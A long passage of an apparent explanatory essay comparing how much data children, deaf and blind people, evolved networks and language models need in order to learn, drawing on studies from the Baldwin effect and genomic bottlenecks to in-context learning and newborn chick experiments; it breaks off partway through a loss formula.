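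Blind children learn words more slowly at first. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) asked the parents of 40 blind children, about two years old on average, which words their children said. They compared the answers with those for 6,574 sighted children and found that the blind children were about half a year behind, with wide variation. The kinds of words they said were much the same, including how many referred to things one can see. That delay is large for a two-year-old, but much smaller than one would expect if the speed of learning depended on the volume of sensory data.

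Adults who have been blind from birth also know a good deal about colour. Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow. But when asked about imaginary objects on an island they had never heard of, both groups expected two examples of the same natural kind to match in colour more often than two manufactured objects of the same type. The blind adults had learned how colour works without sight, though conversation hadn't always taught them the colours of particular things.

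Dale and Sonksen reported in 2002 that about a third of the children in their study with little or no sight stalled in their development or lost skills in their early years. Some conditions that damage the eyes also affect the brain, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the lack of visual input.

### What a blind child still receives

One reply to Patel and Byrnes is that a blind child still has hearing and touch. Each ear has about 30,000 nerve fibres leading to the brain. If each fibre also carried 10 bits a second, the two ears would deliver 600,000 bits a second, or 15 terabytes by age twelve. That is only a twentieth of the figure for vision, but nearly as much as the information in Qwen 3's training text. Measured in raw bits, then, blind children don't show that people can become intelligent on far less data than a language model receives.

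Blind children do show that most of the visual stream is dispensable. They can learn a cup's shape, its weight and whether it is full by touch, and other people can tell them its colour. Because many of the same facts are available through more than one sense, a child can lose nearly all the bits and still learn many of the facts. This is also a reason to doubt LeCun's comparison. If a child can do without 300 terabytes, including them in the human total does little to establish how much data human learning requires.

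A child born blind lacks one source of data but keeps the brain's inherited learning machinery, some of which is freed for other uses. In people born blind, parts of the cortex that would normally process images respond to speech and Braille instead.

Deafblind people take in even less data. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, and began to learn words at the age of six, when her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled them into her palm. She later graduated from Radcliffe College. But at the Denver rate, she would have heard about 7 million words before she lost her hearing. Carol Chomsky (1986) tested three deafblind adults who followed speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face and neck. Their English was excellent, although some had lost both senses before the age of two.

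Cases like these show that a person can learn a language through a very narrow channel. We can't infer from them how often this happens, since these were exceptional people with devoted teachers. Children who are deafblind from birth often have other disabilities too, so it is hard to say why many of them acquire little language.

### Growing up deaf

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million language tokens and are still fully intelligent. They probably do take in fewer, because they can follow a signed conversation only while looking at it. But part of the difference comes from counting signs instead of words. Bellugi and Fischer found in 1972 that people produce about half as many signs as words per second, yet take about the same time to express an idea, because a single sign can express what takes several words in English.

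Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn sign language on much the same timetable as hearing children learn speech. Most deaf children don't have that chance, because more than nine in ten have hearing parents, many of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born. A child who also gets too little access to speech through hearing aids or implants can reach school age with hardly any language.

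Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002) compared two groups of deaf adults who had learned American Sign Language between the ages of about nine and fifteen. One group had grown up hearing and speaking English before becoming deaf. The other had been deaf from birth and had little language before learning to sign. After decades of signing, the first group did well on tests of ASL grammar and the second did poorly. An early language, whether signed or spoken, also helped with English. Deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well in English as hearing people who had learned it after another spoken language.

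On the table's figures, the adults who had missed out on early language had received hundreds of terabytes through their eyes as children, as much as anyone else. They lacked only something like the 40 megabytes in the table's last row. Blind children get those 40 megabytes without the visual data, and they mostly catch up. This fits Patel's and Byrnes's view that volume isn't what matters, but it also shows that human learning depends heavily on a small amount of the right data at the right age.

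Growing up without a conventional language also impairs some kinds of reasoning. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned one and communicated with gestures of their own. They had jobs and handled money, but when they had to show how many objects they had seen, they were often off by one or two for any number above three. Seeing sets of four, five and six objects every day had not been enough to teach them exact numbers.

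Some abilities can recover. Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested deaf Nicaraguans on stories in which a person acts on a mistaken belief, such as looking for a toy where it no longer is. The older signers, who had learned an early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language with few signs for thinking and knowing, did worse than younger ones at predicting what the person would do. About two years later, the older signers had learned more of these signs and did better on the stories.

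Nicaraguan Sign Language began with very little data. Deaf children in Nicaragua first came together in large numbers when a school opened in Managua in 1977, and they brought only the gestures they used at home. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) asked signers of different ages to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a street. The oldest signers usually showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. Those who had joined the school later, as small children, more often made one sign for rolling followed by another for going down. The older signers they had learned from seldom did this, so at least part of the grammar came from the children's own way of learning and not from the data they received.

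## Simulations of evolution shaping a learner

Researchers can simulate evolution on a small scale to see how inherited structure affects learning. An inner loop trains each learner on a task, and an outer loop keeps the starting points that led to the best results.

Let θ be everything the learner inherits, which may include its starting weights, its wiring and its rule for changing the weights. For a task T, the inner loop turns θ and a few examples, D(T), into a trained learner, U(θ, D(T)). L(T) is that learner's error on new cases of the task. The outer loop looks for the θ that makes this average as small as possible:

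F(θ) = average over tasks T of L(T) for the learner U(θ, D(T))

Suppose every task is a rule of the form y = ax, where a is 8, 10 or 12. The learner sees one example and moves its estimate of a halfway to the right value. If it starts at 0, it ends at 4, 5 or 6, and is wrong by 5 on average. If it starts at 10, it ends at 9, 10 or 11, and is wrong by two thirds on average. An outer loop that can change only the starting value will therefore settle on 10. If it can change the learning rule, it might instead make the learner move all the way, which leaves no error from any starting value.

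The formula treats a better prior and a better method alike, but they differ on unfamiliar tasks. If a is −10, the learner that starts at 10 and moves halfway is wrong by 10, twice as much as the learner that starts at 0. The learner that moves all the way is still exactly right. (If the examples contained random errors, moving all the way would be a mistake, so this rule isn't the best one everywhere either.)

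### How learning can guide evolution

An animal that learns to crack nuts doesn't pass the skill to its young through its genes. Biologists call the idea that it might Lamarckian inheritance, and it has little support. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can still steer evolution, an idea known as the Baldwin effect. An animal born with most of what a skill requires can learn the rest and benefit from it, so selection favours genes that would be useless to an animal that couldn't learn.

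*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates an extreme case in which only one of 2^20 (1,048,576) possible neural networks is useful to an organism. Each network has 20 possible connections, and a separate gene controls each one. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (the organism switches it on or off during its life). A network with 19 correct connections is no more useful than one with none, so without learning, selection can't favor any organism over another until one gets all 20 right by chance.

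*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the simulation as having 1,000 organisms in each generation, each with 1,000 trials in its life. At first, half the genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. To learn, an organism set all its switches at random on every trial, and if it hit on the good network it kept those settings. The earlier it succeeded, the more likely it was to become a parent.

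An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. About three of the first 1,000 organisms would have had no wrong genes. If one of those has ten switches, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and 1,000 guesses give it a 62 percent chance of finding the network. If it does, its genes spread, even though they specify only half of the solution.

After about 20 generations the 0s had disappeared, and the genes stayed at roughly 55 percent 1s and 45 percent ?s. Without learning, the same evolutionary search never found a solution. Even if one organism had been born with all 20 connections right, mating would probably have broken up the combination in its offspring.

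A typical organism at the end of the simulation had 11 correct settings from birth and 9 left to learn. It needed about 512 guesses on average, compared with about a million for an organism that had to learn all 20. The 11 inherited settings, each one bit of information, made learning about 2,000 times faster. There was little selection pressure to fix the remaining nine, because most organisms could already find them within their lifetimes.

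Learning did not reduce the total search, however. Twenty generations of 1,000 organisms could make as many as 20 million guesses, many more than there are possible networks. Learning moved the search from producing new organisms to running trials within an organism's lifetime. Hinton and Nowlan argue that this helps because a trial takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism.

They also point out that an organism has to recognise the good network when it finds it. Evolution must therefore have already supplied some test of success, such as the inborn rewards Marblestone has in mind. The good network also stays the same in every generation, so the simulation shows how evolution can build in part of one solution, but can't show whether evolution produces a learner that picks up many different tasks quickly.

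### Selecting networks for what they can learn

Midler and Vazquez ran both loops, evolution and learning, on ordinary neural networks. They briefly trained each network in a population with gradient descent, the standard training method, then scored the networks and picked parents from the best three. Each child received its parent's weights from before training, with small random changes. A parent's learning therefore affected how many children it had, but not the weights they inherited.

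In one task the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent alone and selection alone both produced networks that managed all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined procedure, the network lasted only 5.3 steps on average, no better than an untrained one at 6.9. Midler and Vazquez still saw signs of hidden learning, because the network was consistent about which way to push and agreed with the successful networks more often than chance. They didn't report whether it later learned the pole task faster.

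Midler and Vazquez did test that on a second task, in which a network learns facts about eight plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should answer "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each generation had 100 networks, each trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Over 4,000 generations, performance after this short training didn't improve. But when they let the networks train longer, the number of epochs needed to get over 99 percent right fell steadily, from 1,597 with no evolution to 148 at the end.

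The order of learning also changed across generations. Networks normally learn the broadest distinctions first, separating plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later robins from canaries. Midler and Vazquez tracked this by measuring how differently a network's inner layer responded to each item. In networks from the middle generations, the two broadest distinctions emerged together. In networks from the latest generations, the responses to all the items already differed widely when training began, and those differences hardly changed.

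This is an elevenfold gain in training time, but not in sample efficiency as usually understood, because the evolved network learned the same facts in fewer passes. Midler and Vazquez also didn't test it on a plant or animal that was new to its ancestors. Evolution used 100 × 100 × 4,000, or 40 million, epochs to save each later learner 1,449, so it would take about 28,000 such learners to save as many epochs as evolution used.

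*eLife* published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in August 2026 with an assessment that called the work useful but its evidence incomplete. One of the two reviewers asked how much of the gain came from selection, and wanted a comparison with networks that go through repeated rounds of brief training and random changes without selection. The reviewer also found it implausible that a genome would carry every weight, and thought that evolution should prepare a network for a range of tasks, as the average in F(θ) requires, rather than for one.

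The other reviewer doubted that the method was new. Midler and Vazquez had described Hinton and Nowlan's model as one in which parents pass on what they learned, but its organisms inherit only the switches, not the settings their parents found. There was also already MAML, a 2017 method that uses gradient descent to find starting weights from which a few steps of training work well, and a 2020 version that uses evolution to find those weights.

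This reviewer also suspected that the result depends heavily on how long each network trains before selection. Keesing and Stork's *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990) had found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. With too much learning, every network ends up equally good, so selection can't favor the ones that started out better.

The reviewer guessed that evolution had pushed the network's responses to the eight items so far apart that training only had to attach the right facts to each. That would explain both why the network learned quickly and why it didn't learn in the expected order. It would also mean that the network no longer represented what robins and canaries have in common, which a learner needs to make a good guess about a sparrow.

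### Passing a network through a small genome

The reviewer's complaint about inheriting every weight doesn't apply to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). The paper tests co-author Zador's idea that a small genome forces evolution to find general rules. A small network serves as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons, much like the molecular tags on real cells, and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons produces all the weights of a much larger network.

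Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy became the large network's starting weights for the next round. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times, then tested the large network on new images using only the weights the small network had generated.

| Task | Compression | Correct before further training | Correct after full ordinary training |
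|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Chance accuracy is 10 percent in each case. At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers replace 636,010. But training the genome took 500 rounds of 10,000 images each, or about 83 passes through the set of digits, compared with about 20 for a network trained in the ordinary way.

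On the photographs, the inherited weights gave the network a head start but didn't make it learn faster. From 76 percent onwards, it improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached 76 percent through training. This is to be expected, since Shuvaev and colleagues set up the outer loop to reward good performance before any learning. Midler and Vazquez rewarded performance after learning, and got networks that started out no better but learned faster.

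A head start still reduces the number of examples a learner needs, at least if the new task is similar enough. Shuvaev and colleagues gave the network evolved on photographs a new task, reading house numbers. It needed about one epoch of training, compared with about 20 from random weights. Copying all the weights of a network trained on the photographs worked equally well, but required 92 times as many values. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy in 3.2 epochs, compared with 4.8 for the exact copy.

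The digit network had no advantage in recognising clothes, and learned slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. Transferring only the last two layers of the photograph network also slowed learning on the house numbers. The early layers seem to hold features useful for many kinds of image, while the late layers are specific to the original task.

Compression also helped a simulated cheetah that had to run as fast as possible. Ordinary training often led it to tumble along on its head or slide on its back. Networks compressed through the small genome ran normally, and these networks adapted faster when Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50 percent stronger. This supports Zador's suspicion about small genomes, although the compression here was only about fivefold.

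Shuvaev and colleagues call their procedure biologically unrealistic because the weights learned in each generation directly shape the next genome. Their strongest compression was about 3,500-fold on a video game, far short of the roughly 600,000-fold that Zador's count of the brain's connections would require.

### Networks that resemble the visual cortex before training

An outer loop can also choose the wiring and leave every weight random. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested how much wiring alone can do. They showed images to dozens of untrained networks and tried to predict the activity of monkey and human visual cortex from weighted sums of each network's outputs.

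The study compared convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. As the researchers added more random features to the last layer, the convolutional networks improved far more than the others. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some of them rivalled AlexNet, a network trained on over a million labelled photographs, at predicting the activity of cells in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain. In people, they came close to AlexNet for the early visual areas but reached only about 70 percent of its performance for the higher ones.

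When Kazemian and colleagues scrambled the pixels so that each convolutional unit sampled scattered points instead of a small patch, the predictions got worse. But the weighted sums were fitted to brain recordings, so the comparison still involved some training. In an earlier paper, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found that nine quite different designs could all predict activity in a high-level human visual area once they had been trained on images and fitted to the brain data.

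The results of such comparisons also depend on technical choices. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than a trained one did on images of 224 by 224 pixels. At 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in training, the two scored almost the same, 0.045 and 0.046. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) attributes the ranking to a convention for rescaling activity inside the network. Even so, *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) finds that standard training with labelled images improves predictions of V1 only modestly over random weights. The early stages of vision may therefore need little learning.

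Kazemian and colleagues' best untrained network resembled the cortex, but when they trained a simple classifier on its outputs, it was far worse than AlexNet at naming scenes. Bonner thinks the right blueprint could "dramatically accelerate learning". The comparison with the cortex doesn't test that, because it measures similarity to brains, not how many examples a network needs.

Evolution seems to have produced convolution in at least one animal. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fruit fly's optic lobe as about as close to a literal convolutional network as biology could get, with the same circuit repeated across a regular grid. Flies raised in darkness develop almost normal vision, so experience probably does little to set up these connections.

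### Why the gains can't be carried over to humans

The researchers chose the tasks in each of the evolutionary simulations, and the size of the gain depends on that choice. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, the 11 inherited settings make learning about 2,000 times faster only while the good network stays the same. If the good network changes so that one of those settings is wrong, an organism that inherits all 11 can never find it. Shuvaev and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect, with a roughly twentyfold gain on house numbers and a small loss on clothes.

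To calculate the gain for people, we would need to know which tasks our ancestors had to learn, how much their survival depended on learning them quickly, and how similar those tasks are to the ones people learn today. We would also need a human brain without the inherited structure for comparison, which nobody can build. The simulations make it plausible that a few megabytes could save a child an enormous amount of experience, but they are equally compatible with a modest saving.

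## In-context learning as the machine counterpart of an evolved learner

In the simulations of evolution, researchers set up an outer loop to favour networks that learn well. Pretraining optimises a network only to predict the next token. It still produces a learner, because the best way to predict much of human writing is to work out a pattern from the preceding text.

In a vocabulary list, for example, a network that has read "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" predicts the next word better if it has picked up that each French word is followed by its English translation. In a novel where everyone calls the postman "the Admiral", it predicts better if it has picked up the nickname. Each text is a small task with its own examples, and a network that learns from the first few makes fewer errors on the rest. Over trillions of tokens, training strengthens whatever in the weights makes this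 learning possible.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, describes pretraining in these terms. It calls the training of the weights an outer loop and the adaptation within one passage an inner loop, which it names in-context learning. The paper leaves open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or recognised tasks from its training. The vocabulary list can't settle this, because a model trained on a lot of French has already learned what "chien" means, and the examples only show it what to do with that knowledge.

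### What makes a network learn from its input

A transformer's attention mechanism lets each position in the input draw on information from earlier positions. Suppose the input is "dax 4, wug 7, fep 2, wug" and the right answer is 7. One layer adds information about each word to the position of the number that follows it, so the position of the 7 also carries "wug". In the next layer, the final "wug" matches the "wug" stored with the 7, and the network copies the 7. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, found two steps of this kind in a small transformer. The weights don't change during these steps, which also work for words that never appeared in training.

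Not all training data lead a network to learn in context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then one more for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the label or copy it from a matching character among the eight. To see which it did, Chan and colleagues tested it on new characters whose labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so memorised labels would not help.

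The network learned from its input only if the character in question appeared several times in the same sequence and the data contained many different characters, each of them rare. Going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved in-context learning and made the network worse at memorising labels. Chan and colleagues were surprised that more variation between drawings of the same character also helped. It did so because it hindered memorising more than it hindered learning from the input.

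Ordinary text has both properties. An unusual surname may be absent from a million pages and then appear forty times in one article. The design of the network also matters. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads its input one item at a time, didn't learn in context from the same data. Among networks that did, the ability faded in some runs as training went on and they came to rely on what they had memorised.

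### A worked example with linear rules

Amodei told Patel about an early model that could continue a list of houses with their floor areas and prices. It had never seen the list, but it filled in the next price by a rough linear regression (fitting a straight line to data). Garg, Tsipras and colleagues studied this ability in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), where they controlled everything the network had seen.

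They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch, without any text. Each task was a rule of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

with 20 hidden numbers, the w's, drawn at random. The input listed examples of the rule, each with 20 values of x and the resulting y, and the network had to predict y for a new set of x's. Each example gives one equation for the 20 unknowns, so 20 examples are enough to find them exactly. The standard way to do that is least squares, and no other method does better on this problem.

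On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, least squares has an average error of 0.5 after 10 examples and 0 after 20. The trained transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares throughout. On new rules, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

Memorising the training rules can't explain this. The network was trained on 32 million rules (500,000 steps with 64 rules each), but using even the closest of them in place of a new rule would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained the network on only 10,000 different rules, the closest would have given an error of 0.5, yet the network still did about as well.

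The inner loop was therefore close to the best possible, but the outer loop used up to 1.3 billion examples, at about 40 per rule, to produce a learner that needs 20 to 40 examples. An engineer who already knows that the rules are linear can write a least squares program in a few lines and skip the training.

The outer loop is more useful when nobody knows how to write a suitable learning algorithm by hand. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on random trees four questions deep. The transformer could then learn a new tree from 100 examples better than standard tree-learning methods could. Its training had given it a prior for the kind of tree the researchers generated, while the standard methods have to work for all kinds.

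Whether a network acquires a general method depends on how varied its training tasks are. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained networks on linear rules with eight hidden numbers, added random noise to the answers, and varied the number of different rules used in training. With up to about 64 rules, the network behaved as if no others existed, averaging the training rules with weights proportional to exp(−2E), where E is the sum of a rule's squared errors on the examples so far. A rule whose E is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh of that rule's weight. This is the best possible method for the training rules, but it does badly on new ones.

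With more rules, the network moved towards ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise and doesn't assume a fixed list of rules. Further training on the same rules made the network more specialised to them until the number of rules passed a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, above which it made the network better at rules it had never seen. Raventós and colleagues call these "fundamentally new tasks", which seems too strong, since all of them were linear with eight hidden numbers. The experiment shows that a network can learn a whole family of rules from a sample of it, but not that the network could then learn a curve.

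Amodei saw something similar with text. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on fiction, didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing. Models began to generalise well with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on text from all over the web.

### Comparisons with people

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave people a task like Chan and colleagues'. A ring of seven pictures and seven digits surrounded a picture in the centre of the screen, and participants had to press the correct digit. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the copy of the central picture in the ring, but nobody told participants this. They could either discover this rule or memorise which digit went with which picture.

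Each group had 150 training trials. One group saw a new central picture on every trial, while another saw only three central pictures, one of them 139 times. When tested on unfamiliar pictures, the first group got 86 percent right and the second 17 percent, where guessing would give 10 percent. On familiar pictures with no copy in the ring, where only memory could help, the first group got 7 percent right and the second 97 percent.

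Small transformers divided in the same way. Both people and networks switched from learning the rule to memorising when the most common picture appeared about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, which is roughly how word frequencies fall off in natural languages. Chan and colleagues had found that a network could learn in both ways at this point, but in Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's study some networks learned the rule, others memorised, and none did both well. Training on an equal mix of varied and repetitive trials worked better, with about 62 percent of the networks and 34 percent of the people learning in both ways.

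Only people benefited from seeing the trials in a particular order. Those who saw varied pictures first were better at applying the rule than those who began with repetition, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. The networks forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. (The paper's methods section lists the two orders the other way round, but its abstract, results and discussion agree.)

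These similarities are in what people and networks learn from a given mix of examples. The networks trained on far more examples, 5,000 batches of 128 trials, or 640,000 in all, which is over 4,000 times the participants' 150. But the networks started from random weights, while the participants had years of experience with pictures and puzzles and knew from the instructions that there was a rule. A pretrained model with the 150 trials in its input would be a closer match for an adult.

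Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, made that kind of comparison with a task from an earlier study of people. Each of 25 coloured animals belongs at one point on a five-by-five grid. The colour determines the column and the animal determines the row, or the other way round. The learner sees one colour with all five animals and one animal with all five colours, nine of the 25 in total, which is enough to work out the other sixteen.

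In the earlier study, 47 of 58 people placed the remaining animals correctly when they saw all the examples of one colour together and then all those of one animal, compared with 36 of 60 who saw the same examples in random order. A network that Russin and colleagues trained from scratch on the nine examples learned them but couldn't combine them to place the other sixteen. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, given the nine examples in their input, did well on the other sixteen and, like people, did better when related examples came together. Both models did badly when Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that each coordinate depended on both the colour and the animal.

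People do better than models in several newer tests. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses text adventures in which a hidden rule links a guardian's class and role to the weapon that defeats it. A ranger might require a colossal weapon and a berserker a grey one, so a guardian who is both can be defeated only with a colossal grey weapon. In other games, the rule determines which steps to take and in what order. Players read accounts of earlier adventures that contain enough information to find the rule. On average, people beat the best model by 13 percent at winning efficiently and by 30 percent at stating the rule. However, only seven people played, and most of the models were light or mid-sized, such as GPT-5.4-mini.

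In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, and all had a higher total score than Claude, the best model tested. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025), people and models played a game of inferring a mathematical concept from example numbers. People could generalise from a single number, but the models needed more.

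People don't outperform language models on every task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people played 100 short games each. Models that reasoned at length before answering did at least as well as people at inference but worse at sampling. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that a language model fine-tuned on people's answers reproduced human learning curves better than the best Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to possible rules. But the fine-tuning had covered all the rules in the test, so the result is little evidence of how fast the model would learn a new one.

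Most of these studies are small, and several tested models that are now old. But none found that people's advantage was close to the hundred-thousand-fold difference in how many words models and people are exposed to. After pretraining, a model can learn some new rules from about as many examples as an adult needs.

### Amodei's spectrum

Amodei puts human learning on a scale that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reactions. The stages of a language model's learning fall between these points, so some kinds of human learning have no exact counterpart. Pretraining and reinforcement learning, for example, lie between evolution and long-term learning. He suggests that a model needs much more training than a person partly because it starts from random weights, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs.

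In-context learning lies between long-term and short-term learning. Amodei compares it to learning on the job, only a little weaker and shorter-lived, and thinks a million tokens can be worth days of human learning. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. When Patel asked why laboratories still build training environments for particular skills, he said the laboratories want breadth, as with GPT-2's training text.

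Comparing pretraining to evolution affects how we count its trillions of tokens, but isn't needed to measure how well a model learns in context. If pretraining plays the role of evolution, those tokens are comparable to the lives of a child's ancestors, which nobody includes when counting the words the child has heard. If it plays the role of childhood instead, the tokens should be compared with those words, and the gap between the model's data and the child's is as large as it first looked.

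### Where pretraining differs from evolution

Patel's point that the genome is far smaller than a model's weights counts against treating pretraining as evolution, and so does the amount of information each learner adds later. At one bit per letter, a million tokens of input add only about half a megabyte to a large model's 10 terabytes. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores just one bit, a person can add up to 12.5 terabytes to an inheritance of less than one gigabyte. A person can therefore gain nearly all of their information during life, while a model gets nearly all of its information from pretraining, the stage that is supposed to correspond to evolution.

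Pretraining gives a model French and the rules of chess before its first prompt, but humans have to learn both after birth. Pretraining must therefore correspond to childhood and school as well as to evolution. Amodei's halfway position allows for this, but it also means that some of the trillions of training tokens count as childhood learning, and nobody knows how many.

The part that corresponds to evolution might be small. Garg and colleagues' transformer learned a method but no facts about the world. It takes up 19 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so the genome could hold about 40 copies. Although the transformer could learn only one narrow kind of rule, it shows that an outer loop can use a billion examples and still produce something small enough to inherit.

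Critics of the analogy also object that evolution and pretraining accumulate learning differently. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes over a billion adjustments in 20 years. Nearly all that learning is lost when the animal dies, and evolution takes only one small step per generation. Pretraining adjusts the same weights after every batch and keeps the result, so it can store knowledge directly. On this view, evolution is more like engineers choosing a network's design and settings, and pretraining is more like childhood.

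These critics add that humans use culture to pass on some of what they learn. They estimate that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived this way, it would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. A child who learns algebra in a year benefits from centuries of work on how to write it down and explain it. Some of the brain's apparent efficiency may therefore come from good teaching material. But this can't explain much of the gap between humans and language models, because the models train on writing from the same culture.

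### What a model can't keep or can't learn

A model loses what it learned in context once the context is gone. Patel contrasts this with his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He says models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei replies that a model can read a whole codebase in its context and immediately learn what takes a new programmer months.

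A model that forgets the examples in its input doesn't need new data, because a user can put the same examples in again the next day. But the input has limited space. At Gemini 2.0's rate of converting video, a million tokens hold less than an hour of footage, which is very little for learning to edit. Amodei regards longer inputs as an engineering problem. In February 2026 he saw a good chance that models would be able to learn on the job within a year or two.

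People also face a trade-off between learning quickly and remembering. In experiments that Russin and colleagues cite, people learned faster when they could hold a task in working memory, but they remembered less of it later. Russin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they blocked some of a network's attention to the examples in its input. The network made more errors, so training changed its weights more, and it did better when tested without the examples. A person can use working memory and form lasting memories at the same time, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

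In-context learning can work poorly for rules unlike those in the training data. Russin and colleagues trained a network on many tasks in which a single feature, such as the length of a line, decided which category an item belonged to. The network could learn new rules of that kind in context, but it did poorly when the category depended on length and angle together. People find such categories hard to put into words and learn them gradually, by trial and error. The network could also learn them once Russin and colleagues let its weights change.

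A pretrained model that meets a rule it can't learn in context also has to learn it by changing its weights, which usually takes many more examples. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's experiment, people memorised their pictures within 150 trials, while the networks were given 640,000. The networks had no earlier experience, so it is still unclear how much of that difference comes from what the participants already knew.

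## What newborn animals know before they learn

Researchers can choose every image that some newborn animals see, whereas they can't remove an adult's earlier experience. In a controlled-rearing experiment, they raise an animal from birth in surroundings they have designed. If the animal can do something those surroundings gave it no chance to learn, it must have been born with most of that ability. If similar animals raised with different images develop different abilities, the images caused the difference.

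Newly hatched chicks suit this method, as Wood and Wood (2015) argue in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*. They can walk and feed themselves on their first day, whereas a baby monkey needs a caregiver, whose face and hands it would see. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test which object a chick recognises without training it.

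### Chicks that grow up with one object

For *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* (2013), Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one in its own white box with a screen at either end. During the first week, the only object in the box was a virtual one that appeared on one screen at a time. It rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, so the chick never saw it from other angles.

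In the second week, each chick had a 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed its own object from one of twelve ranges of angles, eleven of them new. The other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, from the angle at which the chick was used to seeing its own object. A chick that compared images pixel by pixel would usually have gone to the wrong screen, because the unfamiliar object usually looked more like what it had seen before.

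Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, report that 87 percent of the chicks did better than chance at recognising their object from new angles. Wood and Wood later found that three still images, 15 degrees apart, were enough for chicks to do this.

### Networks in a copy of the box

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the box in a video game engine. A simulated chick walked to random spots and turned its head in all directions while a camera on its head took ten small images a second. They collected 80,000 images for each version of the experiment and trained vision transformers on them from scratch. These networks cut an image into patches and learn which patches to relate, without convolution's built-in rule that neighbouring pixels belong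 together. They came in four sizes, from 5.8 million to 59 million weights.

The images had no labels. Instead, the network learned from time, since two images taken a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing. It turned each image into a list of numbers, and training reduced this loss:

loss = −log [ (e^(2s₁) + e^(2s₂)) / (sum of e^(2s) over all the other images in the batch) ]

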